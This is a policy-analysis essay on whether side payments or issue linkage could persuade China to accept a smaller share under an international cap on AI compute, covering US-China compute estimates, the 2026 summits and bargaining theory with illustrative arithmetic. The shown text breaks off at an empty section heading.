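# Side payments and issue linkage to compensate states accepting smaller AI compute quotas

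## Compute quotas and the present gap between the United States and China

Researchers have proposed several international agreements that would limit computing power for artificial intelligence. Such a limit can raise the question of how much of the permitted total each state may hold. The United States has roughly ten times as much AI computing power as China, so the simplest ways of setting a limit would leave China with the smaller share for as long as the limit lasted. China might agree to that only if it got something in return. The other side could offer money, goods or services (a side payment), or make the AI limit part of a wider bargain in which China gains on some other matter (issue linkage).

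*Compute* means the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Training produces the model by adjusting billions of internal parameters against large amounts of data. Running the model, or inference, happens each time someone gives the finished model a task. Specialised chips in data centres do most of both. Analysts measure the amount of calculation in a training run in FLOPs (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic) and a chip's speed in FLOPs per second. Since chips differ a lot in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same total performance.

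Algorithms and data matter too, and better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute. But algorithms can't be tracked the way chips can, because they move as files or in people's heads. Chips are physical, expensive and made in very few places. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks in their production. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that frontier AI chips need. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. Only the Dutch firm ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a fairly small number of plants could therefore follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

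### Capping training runs and capping chips

A *cap* is an agreed upper limit on compute, applied to either training runs or chip stocks. A cap on training runs sets a maximum number of FLOP for any single run. The same limit applies to every developer everywhere, so there is no total to divide. A cap on chip stocks limits how many chips (or H100-equivalents) may exist or operate, so someone has to decide how many each state gets. A state's *compute quota* is the part of the capped total that it may hold or use. Inspectors can count a stock of chips, at least in principle, but to enforce a cap on runs they have to know what the chips are doing.

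Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out a full draft treaty in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards AI much smarter than humans as an extinction risk. Their central limit is a cap on runs, with a rule about where chips may sit:

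- Nobody may carry out a training run above $10^{24}$ FLOP.
- Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Runs below $10^{22}$ FLOP are free.
- Any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, must be in a monitored facility.

By the estimates that Scher and colleagues use, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about $4\times10^{24}$ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about $5\times10^{24}$, so the ceiling is low enough to prohibit both training runs. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, because developers could otherwise keep improving their models without exceeding the ceiling.

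Some rough arithmetic shows how the numbers fit together. An H100 performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second at its peak, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. A run at the ceiling then takes

$$\frac{10^{24}}{4\times10^{14}} = 2.5\times10^{9}\ \text{chip-seconds},$$

or about 79 years on one chip. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would finish in a month. Sixteen of them would need five years, which is presumably why Scher and colleagues felt able to leave groups of that size alone.

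Scher and colleagues set out thresholds and chip rules without assigning any country a share of compute. The limits apply to individual training runs or buildings and are the same in the United States and China. They propose an Executive Council with these two countries as its first members, and they accept that a deal must accommodate the strategic interests of both. They mention inducements (security, and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses), with sanctions as a fallback, but these are meant for other countries joining a coalition that the two powers already lead.

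A uniform cap on training runs probably disadvantages the United States. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. Either country can assemble 1,000 H100s for a month, enough to reach the cap, so a larger stock of chips does not allow a bigger model. It does let a country carry out more permitted runs at once and operate more copies of existing models, which the draft deliberately keeps in use. If a treaty also limits chip production, national stocks stay roughly where they are, so the treaty could fix each country's share of compute without setting quotas. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found caps on chip production in two, including the Scher draft.

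### How large the gap is

*The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) estimates that the United States had roughly 10 times as much AI compute as China in April 2026, with a likely range of 9 to 12 times. The estimate is based on each country's stock of AI processors, weighted by their effectiveness. It implies that China held about 9% of the two countries' combined compute, with a range of just under 8% to 10%.

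Koopmanschap and Barten cite a global count from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch attributes 1.12 million, or about 5.5%, to China. Without an American total, these figures do not yield a US–China ratio, but they fit the general picture of a small Chinese share.

Neither number is firm enough to write into a treaty. According to Phillips-Robins and Tan, analysts have to guess how many chips China already has, how many its factories make, how many it imports legally, how many are smuggled in, and how many years a chip lasts. The Trump administration put Huawei's 2025 production of Ascend AI chips at 200,000, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put it at about 800,000. In the Epoch data, a further 3.36 million chips belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners, three times the figure for China. Companies can also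 use chips remotely by renting computing power in a data centre abroad instead of importing them. A count by location would credit those chips to the host country even if a Chinese company were using all of them. Forecasts of the ratio to 2030 have all the same problems.

The gap in chips is much wider than the gap in models. Scher and colleagues guessed in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably feel that 9% of the compute understates China's standing in the field.

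### Why the simple formulas favour the United States

Suppose the United States holds 100 units of compute and China 10. The table gives the result of some obvious ways to set quotas.

| Rule | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present holdings | 100 | 10 | 10 to 1 |
| Both cut by half | 50 | 5 | 10 to 1 |
| Both give up 5 units | 95 | 5 | 19 to 1 |
| Equal quotas, same total | 55 | 55 | 1 to 1 |
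| Equal quotas at China's present level | 10 | 10 | 1 to 1 |

If the United States holds 100 units of compute and China holds 10, a proportional cut leaves the ratio at 10 to 1 however deep the cut goes. The absolute gap does shrink (from 90 units to 45 when both sides halve), which might matter to Chinese military planners. Cuts of equal size are worse for China than a freeze because they raise the ratio. Equal quotas would require the United States to give up 45 units if the common level were the average of the two holdings, or 90 if it were China's present level, and the United States would presumably want compensation of its own.

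A freeze would let China keep the compute it has today but take away its prospect of catching up. Without a cap, China can narrow the gap by making more chips, importing them, or renting compute. Under a freeze, it has to stay at a tenth of the American level however much its factories improve, which preserves the American lead. How much China loses therefore depends on how fast it would otherwise have closed the gap, and people disagree about that. If quotas are based on holdings at some future date, both governments also have a reason to build as fast as they can before then.

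Some American politicians already argue for tying chip exports to the ratio of American to Chinese compute. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wants officials to approve chip exports to China only while American data-centre compute is at least ten times China's. Phillips-Robins and Tan would accept a slightly lower ratio, perhaps 8 or 9 to 1. These rules would apply to American exporters and would not need China's agreement, but they give some idea of the ratio that an American president would have to defend in Congress.

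### What the two governments agreed in 2026

No government is known to have proposed a compute quota. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at three meetings in 2026, but the outcomes concerned incidents and human control, not amounts of compute.

Trump and Xi first discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May. They signed nothing, and no chips shipped even though Washington had licensed some for sale, according to Stan (2026), *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

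The September round produced more. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes these controls as what Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. So the inducement China had sought most consistently was excluded from the talks before the leaders met. Trump was not seeking limits on AI either. On 24 September, the day of the summit, he said he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same (*Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, Political Wire, 2026, citing Bloomberg).

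The White House summit produced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" for exchanging views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). The White House fact sheet, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) both list these outcomes, so there is no real doubt about them. The Associated Press report in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) found no major breakthroughs. Two days after the Chinese announcement, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel for governing AI and was also willing to keep talking to Washington, as reported by 吴 and 冯 (2026) in *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通*.

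According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on the 10th that the dialogue would advance at the November meeting in Shenzhen. He said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. A week later, no public statement had covered who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

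Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Bessent gave the only specific result on AI the next day, when he said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (Reuters account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese version is vaguer. According to the Xinhua text in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control, with no mention of military decisions. Neither side has explained how the military understanding would work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The news aggregator BigGo Finance reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for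 AI at Third Summit* (2026) that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails", but relying on this would be unwise because neither Bessent's account nor Xinhua's contains anything similar.

Neither government is known to have published a record of a separate session of the dialogue in November, and it is unclear whether officials exchanged testing methods. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

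Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and that there had been few Chinese orders for it. He also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the dispute over AI chips and export controls was unresolved when the leaders parted. They were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, with tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce still to be settled.

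## What side payments and issue linkage are, and when they make agreement possible

Side payments and issue linkage are both *inducements*, things of value that a state gets for accepting a term it would otherwise refuse. If American officials had offered in September 2026 to relax chip export controls in return for a limit on AI, political scientists would have called that issue linkage.

A *side payment* consists of money, goods or services that lie outside the matter under regulation. It flows one way, and the payer can make it as large or small as the bargain needs. In 1877 the British prime minister, Lord Beaconsfield, wanted Austria-Hungary as an ally against Russia and simply asked how much money it wanted. (He didn't get the alliance.)

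*Issue linkage* brings in a second matter in which both sides have a stake. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) defines it as negotiating several issues at the same time for joint settlement. The term means little unless governments could have settled the issues separately. A treaty that joined compute quotas to tariffs would be linkage, since governments often negotiate tariffs on their own, but one with separate quotas for training and inference chips would just have two clauses about AI. *The Politics of Linkage* (Stein 1980) uses a wider definition, in which a state makes its conduct on one issue depend on another state's conduct in a different area. This definition also covers threats, which make refusal worse rather than acceptance better.

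The boundary between the two kinds of inducement is blurry, and some scholars treat a linked concession as a kind of side payment, but the difference matters in practice. A payer can hand over money in advance or place it with a third party, whereas it has to maintain a tariff concession year after year. However, a linked concession may cost the payer very little, because lower tariffs also benefit American importers. Linkage also brings in everyone with a stake in the second issue, including those who will oppose the concession.

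### How two unacceptable deals can add up to an acceptable one

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, noted that most of the famous linkage proposals of their time were attempts by a country that was strong in one area to use that strength as leverage in another. They added a second rationale from the economics of exchange. If an agreement would produce an overall gain but nearly all of it would go to one state, the other has little reason to sign. If a second agreement would mostly benefit that other state, the two can sign both.

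Here is an invented case, with gains and losses measured against having no agreement at all:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap with a small Chinese quota | +25 | −10 |
| Trade concession to China | −8 | +15 |
| Both together | +17 | +5 |

China refuses to accept the cap by itself, and the United States refuses to make the trade concession for nothing, but both gain from exchanging the two. A cash transfer could also secure agreement, but it is hard to imagine Congress voting to send money to Beijing. The main practical advantage of linkage is that it doesn't require such a payment.

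Musgrave (2010), in *Entangling Alliances*, gives a small geometric version of the idea, with a president who makes proposals and two players who can veto them, Congress and a foreign government. Put each of two issues on a line from 0 to 1. The foreign government wants 0 on both and Congress wants 1 on both. Present policy stands at 3/4 on the first issue and 1/4 on the second. Neither policy can move toward the middle on its own, because Congress vetoes any reduction from 3/4 and the foreign government vetoes any increase from 1/4. Now the president proposes 1/2 on both issues at once. Congress's distance from what it wants changes from

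$$\sqrt{\left(\tfrac14\right)^2+\left(\tfrac34\right)^2}\approx 0.79 \quad\text{to}\quad \sqrt{\left(\tfrac12\right)^2+\left(\tfrac12\right)^2}\approx 0.71,$$

and the foreign government's distance shrinks by the same amount. Both accept.

This result depends on how one measures dissatisfaction. If one adds the two distances, each player scores 1 before the deal and 1 after it, so nobody gains. Musgrave's measure treats one large disappointment as worse than two moderate ones. Without that assumption, linkage helps only if the two sides care about the issues to different degrees, as they do in the table above. So a negotiator who wants to link a compute quota to another issue needs one that China values more than the United States does.

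Musgrave mainly studies a less friendly use of linkage, in which a strong state gets a weaker one to accept a lopsided deal. Between 1969 and 1972, Richard Nixon obtained limits on Japanese textile exports by linking them to the return of Okinawa, which the United States still occupied. Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea also threatened the American textile industry, and Nixon had similar leverage over them, but he refused to link trade with security in those cases. Musgrave concludes that an executive's power may lie more in resisting linkage than in forcing it. The American decision to leave chip controls out of the September talks looks like another use of the power to resist linkage.

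### Which issues belong together

Haas (1980), in *Why Collaborate?*, asked what role knowledge plays in how governments define their interests, and so in which issues they treat as one problem. The usual distinction between tactical and substantive linkage goes back to this work. In a *tactical* linkage, one side raises a second issue to extract a concession on the first, and only the bargain connects the two. In a *substantive* linkage, the negotiators settle the issues together because they share an understanding of how the issues affect each other.

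People can disagree about which kind of linkage a negotiation involves. Haas described the United Nations talks on the Law of the Sea as "premature" packaging, a strategy weak states used to combine issues that had little in common except the ocean. The blog post *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011) quotes this judgement and flatly rejects it.

Chip exports are substantively linked to a compute quota, since every chip that China imports would count towards its total. Access to frontier models is too, because it gives China some of what it would have built with the compute it gave up. But the inducements most closely connected to AI also tend to raise China's AI capability, which the payer wants to avoid. Tariff relief undermines the cap much less, though the link is weaker because only the bargain would connect tariffs to the quota.

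### When another issue ruins the deal

Adding issues can also do harm. In *Negotiation arithmetic*, Sebenius (1983) studied how adding or removing issues and parties affects the *zone of possible agreement*, the set of terms that every party prefers to no deal. An added issue can create or widen this zone, but it can also shrink or destroy it, or let one side gain through bargaining power alone.

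Linkage could destroy an agreement. In the package that gives the United States 17 and China 5, for example, China might insist on a further concession that is worth 4 to China but lowers the United States' total by 20, to −3. The United States would then walk away. The sensible response is to drop the new demand, but that may be impossible if the negotiators have already declared that everything must be settled together, or if China's leaders have told their public that they will not sign without the concession.

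Two economic studies support this caution. The working paper *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (2001) models countries connected by trade and cross-border pollution. In this model, requiring agreements to cover both subjects sometimes makes cooperation more viable, sometimes has no effect, and sometimes makes an otherwise workable agreement unstable. In *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, Carraro and Marchiori (2004) credit Tollison and Willett, along with Sebenius, with pioneering issue linkage, and point out that these early works already stressed the higher transaction costs of bargaining over more issues.

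### The acceptance condition

A state that is offered a small quota plus an inducement has to compare the offer with what it expects if there is no agreement (its *no-deal value*). It also has to ask whether the inducement will really come. It should accept if

$$V(\text{small share}) + p \times S \;\ge\; V(\text{no deal}).$$

- $V(\text{small share})$ is the value to the recipient of living under the cap with the smaller quota and no inducement. It includes any safety that the recipient gains because its rival is also under the cap.
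- $S$ is what the inducement is worth to the recipient if it arrives in full and continues.
- $p$ is the *delivery probability*, the recipient's own estimate of the chance that this will happen.

Suppose, using the same invented numbers as the table, that the small share is worth 30 to China, no deal is worth 40, and the inducement is worth 15. The cap alone then leaves China 10 worse off than no deal. If $p$ is the probability, in China's estimate, that the inducement will be delivered, China accepts when $30 + 15p \ge 40$, so $p$ must be at least two thirds. If China thinks there is only an even chance of delivery, the offer is worth 37.5 and China refuses, although the full package would be worth 45.

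A bigger inducement can make up for some distrust:

| Value of the inducement, $S$ | Lowest acceptable $p$ |
|---|---|
| 8 | none is high enough |
| 10 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 0.25 |

The payer has a condition of its own. It makes the offer only if the cap's benefit exceeds the payment's cost plus *erosion*, the amount by which the inducement raises the recipient's AI capability and so undoes part of what the cap achieves:

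$$B > C + E.$$

If the cap is worth 25 to the United States and the payment costs 8, erosion must stay below 17. A gift of chips that strengthened China's AI programme enough to cause erosion of 18 would fail this test, however much China valued the chips. The two inequalities measure value to different governments on separate scales, so subtracting a number in one from a number in the other would be meaningless.

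Meeting one condition can make another harder to meet. Raising $S$ can offset distrust, but it usually raises $C$, and it also raises $E$ if the inducement consists of chips or models. A payer who can raise $p$ instead may be able to secure agreement with a smaller inducement. But the payer's own incentives lower $p$. China will foresee that once it has cut its compute, the United States will already have the cap's benefit of 25 and could save 8 by not paying.

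The simple condition also assumes that a cheated recipient is stuck with the small share. Suppose instead that China could leave the agreement if the inducement failed, and that after the lost time its position would be worth 35. It would then accept if

$$45p + 35(1-p) \ge 40,$$

which needs a delivery probability of only one half. An exit clause could therefore substitute for some of the missing trust, although it would also make the cap less secure and so lower $B$ for the United States.

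Real values would be much harder to determine than these. China has an incentive to exaggerate its no-deal value, because a higher figure would justify a larger inducement. Estimating the sum is a separate problem.

### Trade offers in European alliance talks

It is hard to find out whether linkage works because archives and treaty collections record agreements, while failed talks often leave no document. A researcher who looks only at signed treaties can count how many contain a linked concession, but can't tell how often such offers failed to produce an agreement.

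Poast dealt with this by searching diplomatic histories for failed negotiations over military alliances. The full collection covers 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945 that involved at least one European power. Of these, 181 ended in an alliance and 127 did not. Poast then used matching, which pairs each negotiation that included a trade offer with a similar one that did not and compares the outcomes. The matching accounted for factors such as the participants' military strength and whether a crisis was under way.

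Between 1860 and 1945, a trade offer raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points. Historians may have missed offers in talks that failed, which would make linkage look more successful than it was. After Poast allowed for this, the largest effect compatible with the data was 23 points.

That is still a big effect, but it is based on very few cases. Only 20 of the 308 negotiations included an economic offer, 12 of trade and 8 of aid. Matching can also correct only for recorded differences. If governments made trade offers mainly when they already expected to succeed, some of the effect came from whatever made them expect success.

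In the earlier period, 1815 to 1859, trade offers instead reduced the probability of agreement by 51 percentage points. Poast warns that this sample is tiny, but he had expected no benefit. European governments put little value on trade agreements until Britain and France signed theirs in 1860, and many people on the continent suspected that free trade was a British trick, so $S$ in the acceptance condition was small. The weak Chinese demand for Nvidia's H200 is a modern parallel, because permission to buy something is a poor inducement if the recipient doesn't want to depend on it.

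Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, also tested whether linkage makes promises more reliable, which bears on $p$. The study looked at buffer states, which lie between two rivals and have trouble getting allies to stand by them. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions were invaded and occupied less often than those with ordinary alliances or none, and their partners broke the terms opportunistically less often. So linkage may make a promise more reliable as well as making the initial offer more attractive, perhaps because a partner that breaks the alliance risks its own trade benefits.

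### Package deals in farm trade

In *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions*, Davis (2001) studied American attempts to open the farm markets of Japan and the European Union between 1970 and 1999. Farmers in both places had enough political power to block most concessions. Davis analysed 267 negotiations, each over a single product or product group, and classified the outcomes as no, minor or major liberalisation. She scored the linkage between farming and other sectors from 0, for talks on agriculture alone, to 3, for a package the parties had to accept or reject as a whole.

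The statistical model controlled for factors such as American threats, economic growth and domestic politics. Moving from no linkage to the strongest kind raised the probability of major liberalisation by 70 percentage points in Japan (plus or minus 11) and by 41 points in the European Union. The published article, *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (Davis 2004), again found that institutionalised linkage encouraged farm liberalisation in both places.

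Linkage worked through domestic politics. In the Uruguay Round, the world trade talks of 1986 to 1994, industrial exporters could get what they wanted only if the whole package passed, which gave them a reason to lobby against the farmers. When the head of the trade organisation put everything into a single draft in December 1991, Japan's export association endorsed it and urged the government to be more flexible on agriculture. Japan ended its ban on rice imports two years later. At the Asia-Pacific talks of 1998, by contrast, each country could set its own pace on each sector. Business stayed largely silent, and Japan refused even a small concession on fish.

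I would not read much into the exact sizes here, and the reason is the way the cases are built.

Davis counted products separately, so the Uruguay Round alone accounts for about 21 of the Japanese cases and 26 of the European ones, and these were hardly independent. The top linkage score went to that round and to legal disputes that combined farm and industrial complaints. Anything else that made the Uruguay Round unusual could therefore be mistaken for an effect of linkage. The contrast between rice and fish makes the explanation more believable than the statistics alone would.

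### From allies and trade partners to military rivals

States that negotiate an alliance usually have a common enemy. A trade concession makes the partner richer, and a richer ally is more useful in a war, so the erosion term in the payer's condition is zero or even negative. Between the United States and China, erosion is positive for many of the inducements China would most like to have. Poast chose buffer states as a hard case for keeping promises, and they are one, because an ally might not join the fight. A compute deal is hard for a different reason, which is that a government would have to strengthen its main competitor.

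Davis's cases resemble a deal on AI compute even less. Japan and most members of the European Union were American allies, and the talks took place inside a trade organisation with a common text and procedures for disputes. No such body exists for AI and chips. The lobbying mechanism might partly apply to China, since its exporters would gain from lower tariffs, but they probably could not outweigh the military and the party leadership on a question of national power the way Japanese manufacturers outweighed rice farmers.

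Climate negotiations are a closer parallel in one respect, because they involve limits on something states regard as important to their growth. Jepsen (2011), in *Fra konflikt til kompromis*, found that linkage in the most recent rounds at the time had contributed to agreements on technology, deforestation, adaptation and finance, but had done less for an agreement on cutting emissions. This is discouraging for compute quotas, because they are the counterpart of emission cuts.

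Poast's later work also gives linkage a smaller role. According to a roundtable at ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, he argues in his book on alliance negotiations that success depends on whether the parties' war plans are compatible and whether they have attractive alternatives to an agreement. Washington and Beijing plan for war against each other, and each can keep building data centres if talks fail. Poast's 23 or 36 points, and Davis's 41 or 70, should therefore not be taken as estimates of how much an inducement could add to the chances of a compute agreement.

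Trager (2024) argues in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* that adversaries bargaining over several issues at once can credibly signal which matters most to them. A government negotiating over a single issue can always claim to care about it enormously. If it has to rank chip controls against tariffs, putting one first means admitting that the other matters less, which its opponent can exploit. American negotiators who offered China a choice of inducements would therefore learn more about what each was worth to Beijing than if they asked about them one at a time.

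## Paying, threatening or offering equality

Paying is only one way to get China to accept a small compute quota. The United States could instead threaten to penalize China for refusing, or offer it a quota equal to its own. In the acceptance condition above, a payment adds $pS$ to the value of the small share, a threat lowers the value of no deal, and an equal quota raises the value of the share.

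In the invented numbers used before, China values the small share at 30 and no deal at 40. A certain payment worth 15 lifts the agreement to 45. A certain penalty worth 15 cuts the value of refusing to 25, so China accepts the bare cap at 30. If China doubts that the United States would carry out the threat, and puts the chance at $q$, it accepts when

$$30 \ge 40 - 15q,$$

so $q$ has to be at least two thirds, the same figure as for a payment of that size. The results are very different, though. China ends up with 45 in one case and 30 in the other, and a state that signed only to avoid a penalty will want to leave once the danger of the penalty has passed. The costs to the United States also differ: it has to pay when an inducement works, but it has to carry out a threat only when the threat fails.

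### A gift or the end of a penalty

Baldwin (1971), in *The Power of Positive Sanctions*, objected to treating promises and threats as the same thing, even though their arithmetic is similar. Refusing costs a person $100 whether someone has promised $100 for compliance or threatened a $100 penalty, but people respond differently to losing what they expected to have and to missing what they never expected. Baldwin therefore measures from the target's *baseline of expectations*, the future position the target expects when the attempt to influence it begins. A reward improves on that baseline and a punishment worsens it, so a $100 bonus is not a reward to someone who expected $200.

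The United States imposed broad controls on advanced AI chips for China in October 2022. If it now offered to lift them in return for a quota, the offer would be a reward by Baldwin's definition, because Beijing probably expects the controls to stay, particularly after Washington tightened them in November 2026. Measured from before October 2022, when Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips, the same offer would only end a penalty. Baldwin gives the example of a man who tips a boat and offers to stop if his companion will row, which is attractive only because he is tipping the boat.

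Baldwin's definition covers what a state expects, which can differ from what it thinks it is owed. Chinese officials may expect the controls to stay and still refuse to make concessions in return for their removal, because they think the United States should never have imposed them. In that case, easing the chip controls would win fewer concessions than its commercial value suggests.

The baseline also changes over time. When Trump approved sales of American AI chips to China in late 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that he seemed to have received nothing in return and had won a trade truce six weeks earlier without offering any chips. Once Beijing takes such sales for granted, Washington can no longer offer them as a reward. It can threaten to stop them, but that threat is fairly weak if the Chinese government is making its companies use Huawei chips anyway.

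### Why rivals seldom pay each other

*The trouble with carrots* (Drezner, 1999) defines a carrot as a transfer of benefits, relative to the status quo, that one state offers another in return for a specific concession. Relief from chip controls in return for accepting a quota would qualify, but the 2025 chip sales apparently would not, because there was no visible concession.

Drezner argues that adversaries rarely offer each other inducements, partly because such deals are hard to monitor and enforce. In August 1997 the United States accused Russia of a secret nuclear test after instruments picked up seismic activity in the Kara Sea. It kept up the accusation for months, until outside experts showed that no nuclear blast could have produced those readings. Similarly, an inspector who found a data centre running at full power could not tell from that alone whether it was training new models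 or serving existing ones to customers. Enforcement is difficult because the two sides rarely deliver their halves of a bargain at the same moment, and no court can compel a state that has already received its half to deliver the other.

Adversaries also expect further disputes with each other. A government that expects many of them is reluctant to offer an inducement because it fears weakening its position in the next dispute. Drezner therefore expects it to try coercion first and to offer an inducement only if coercion fails. In Elliott's summary of the argument, an inducement may sometimes be the only viable choice for a government whose demand is non-negotiable.

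Payments do sometimes work. Between 1992 and 1994 the United States used aid to persuade Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan to give up their nuclear stockpiles, although these were new and much weaker states, not rivals. Drezner also lists offers that failed. The Clinton administration offered trade as an inducement but failed to change China's human rights practices. In a case uncomfortably close to a compute quota, Pakistan turned down American aid offered in return for not testing nuclear weapons, because its rival India had the same capability.

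Payments may be rare partly out of habit. *The Logic of Positive Engagement* describes a pervasive conviction among American policymakers that positive inducements are counterproductive, and a scholarly literature that concentrates on punishment. If officials seldom consider paying, the rarity of payments is weak evidence of how well they would work.

### What the case for compensation assumes

The argument for paying China to accept a smaller quota needs four premises:

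1. China loses by accepting the smaller share.
2. Other goods can make up for that loss.
3. The United States can promise those goods in a way that Beijing believes.
4. The payment leaves the cap worth having.

If China doesn't lose from the agreement, there is nothing to compensate. If any of the other assumptions is false, either compensation fails to persuade China to agree or the United States gives up more than the agreement is worth to it.

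### Is the smaller share a loss?

Some American estimates suggest that it might not be. Chris McGuire, who led American AI policy towards China on the National Security Council under Joe Biden and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms this year. If the United States and China start with the earlier figures of 100 and 10 units, and in a year the United States adds 100 while China adds 2 from its own factories, the ratio rises to almost 17 to 1, whereas a freeze would have kept it at 10 to 1.

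China would still have 12 units instead of 10, and it also imports, smuggles and rents compute. But if Washington could close those routes, a freeze might look like a decent offer.

China would also gain some protection from American AI. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that an out-of-control model could threaten the Communist Party's rule, and that the party probably sees the greatest danger in an American company rushing out a model under pressure from competitors and investors. A cap that restrained those companies would have some value to Beijing even if China's own quota were small.

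In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing", meaning slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, collected reactions from Chinese commentators. Ma Jihua, a telecom industry expert, called the slowdown talk a way to stop competitors from narrowing the gap and predicted that no company would really slow down. Li Yong, a trade researcher, considered it a cover for American companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. The article cites the Stanford AI Index, which puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%.

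A state newspaper quoting a telecom expert and trade researchers is better evidence of Beijing's public line than of its private estimates. But these critics can find plenty of support in the American texts. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that coordinated pacing would gain time without sacrificing the American lead. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), describes the plan for China as coordination on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

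China's leaders will judge a freeze against where they expect China to be without one. If they expect to catch up, they will count the freeze as a loss, whatever American analysts think of Huawei's production.

### Second place for good

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China: Trade Throttling for Pacing* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. The subtitle can mean throttling trade or trading away the throttling. On the second reading, the United States would be throttling China and offering to stop if it accepted a quota.

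Amodei's reasoning helps to explain why China might refuse a smaller quota. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger because China could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. A Chinese general could oppose the smaller quota by making the same argument about an American lead. Tariff relief is poor compensation for military subordination, and money may not help much either.

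But the same objection applies to threats. If no payment is big enough to make up for permanent second place, it is hard to see how a penalty of ordinary size could make China accept it. Goldstein and Salib's position is most coherent if the threat is meant to bring China into a deal that offers it something closer to parity instead of permanent second place.

A cap on training runs would also make being behind less of a disadvantage. Amodei's fear is about a lead in unrestricted AI. Under a cap, the country with fewer chips would run fewer copies of a model, but not necessarily a weaker one. That may still be a serious military disadvantage, but it is a smaller one than losing an open race, and perhaps small enough for compensation to offset. A quota that rose on a fixed schedule would reduce it further.

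Equal rules may matter to China even if chip stocks stay unequal. In a post before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV demanded that any rules be equally effective against American companies. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already mostly met this condition. Washington used export controls to take Anthropic's most advanced models off the market for weeks, while its secret licensing system exempts Chinese open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run). But the condition concerns how models are released and audited, and equal compute quotas would be a much bigger American concession. One practical advantage of an equal quota over yearly payments is that China would not have to rely on the United States to keep making them.

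### Pressure instead of payment

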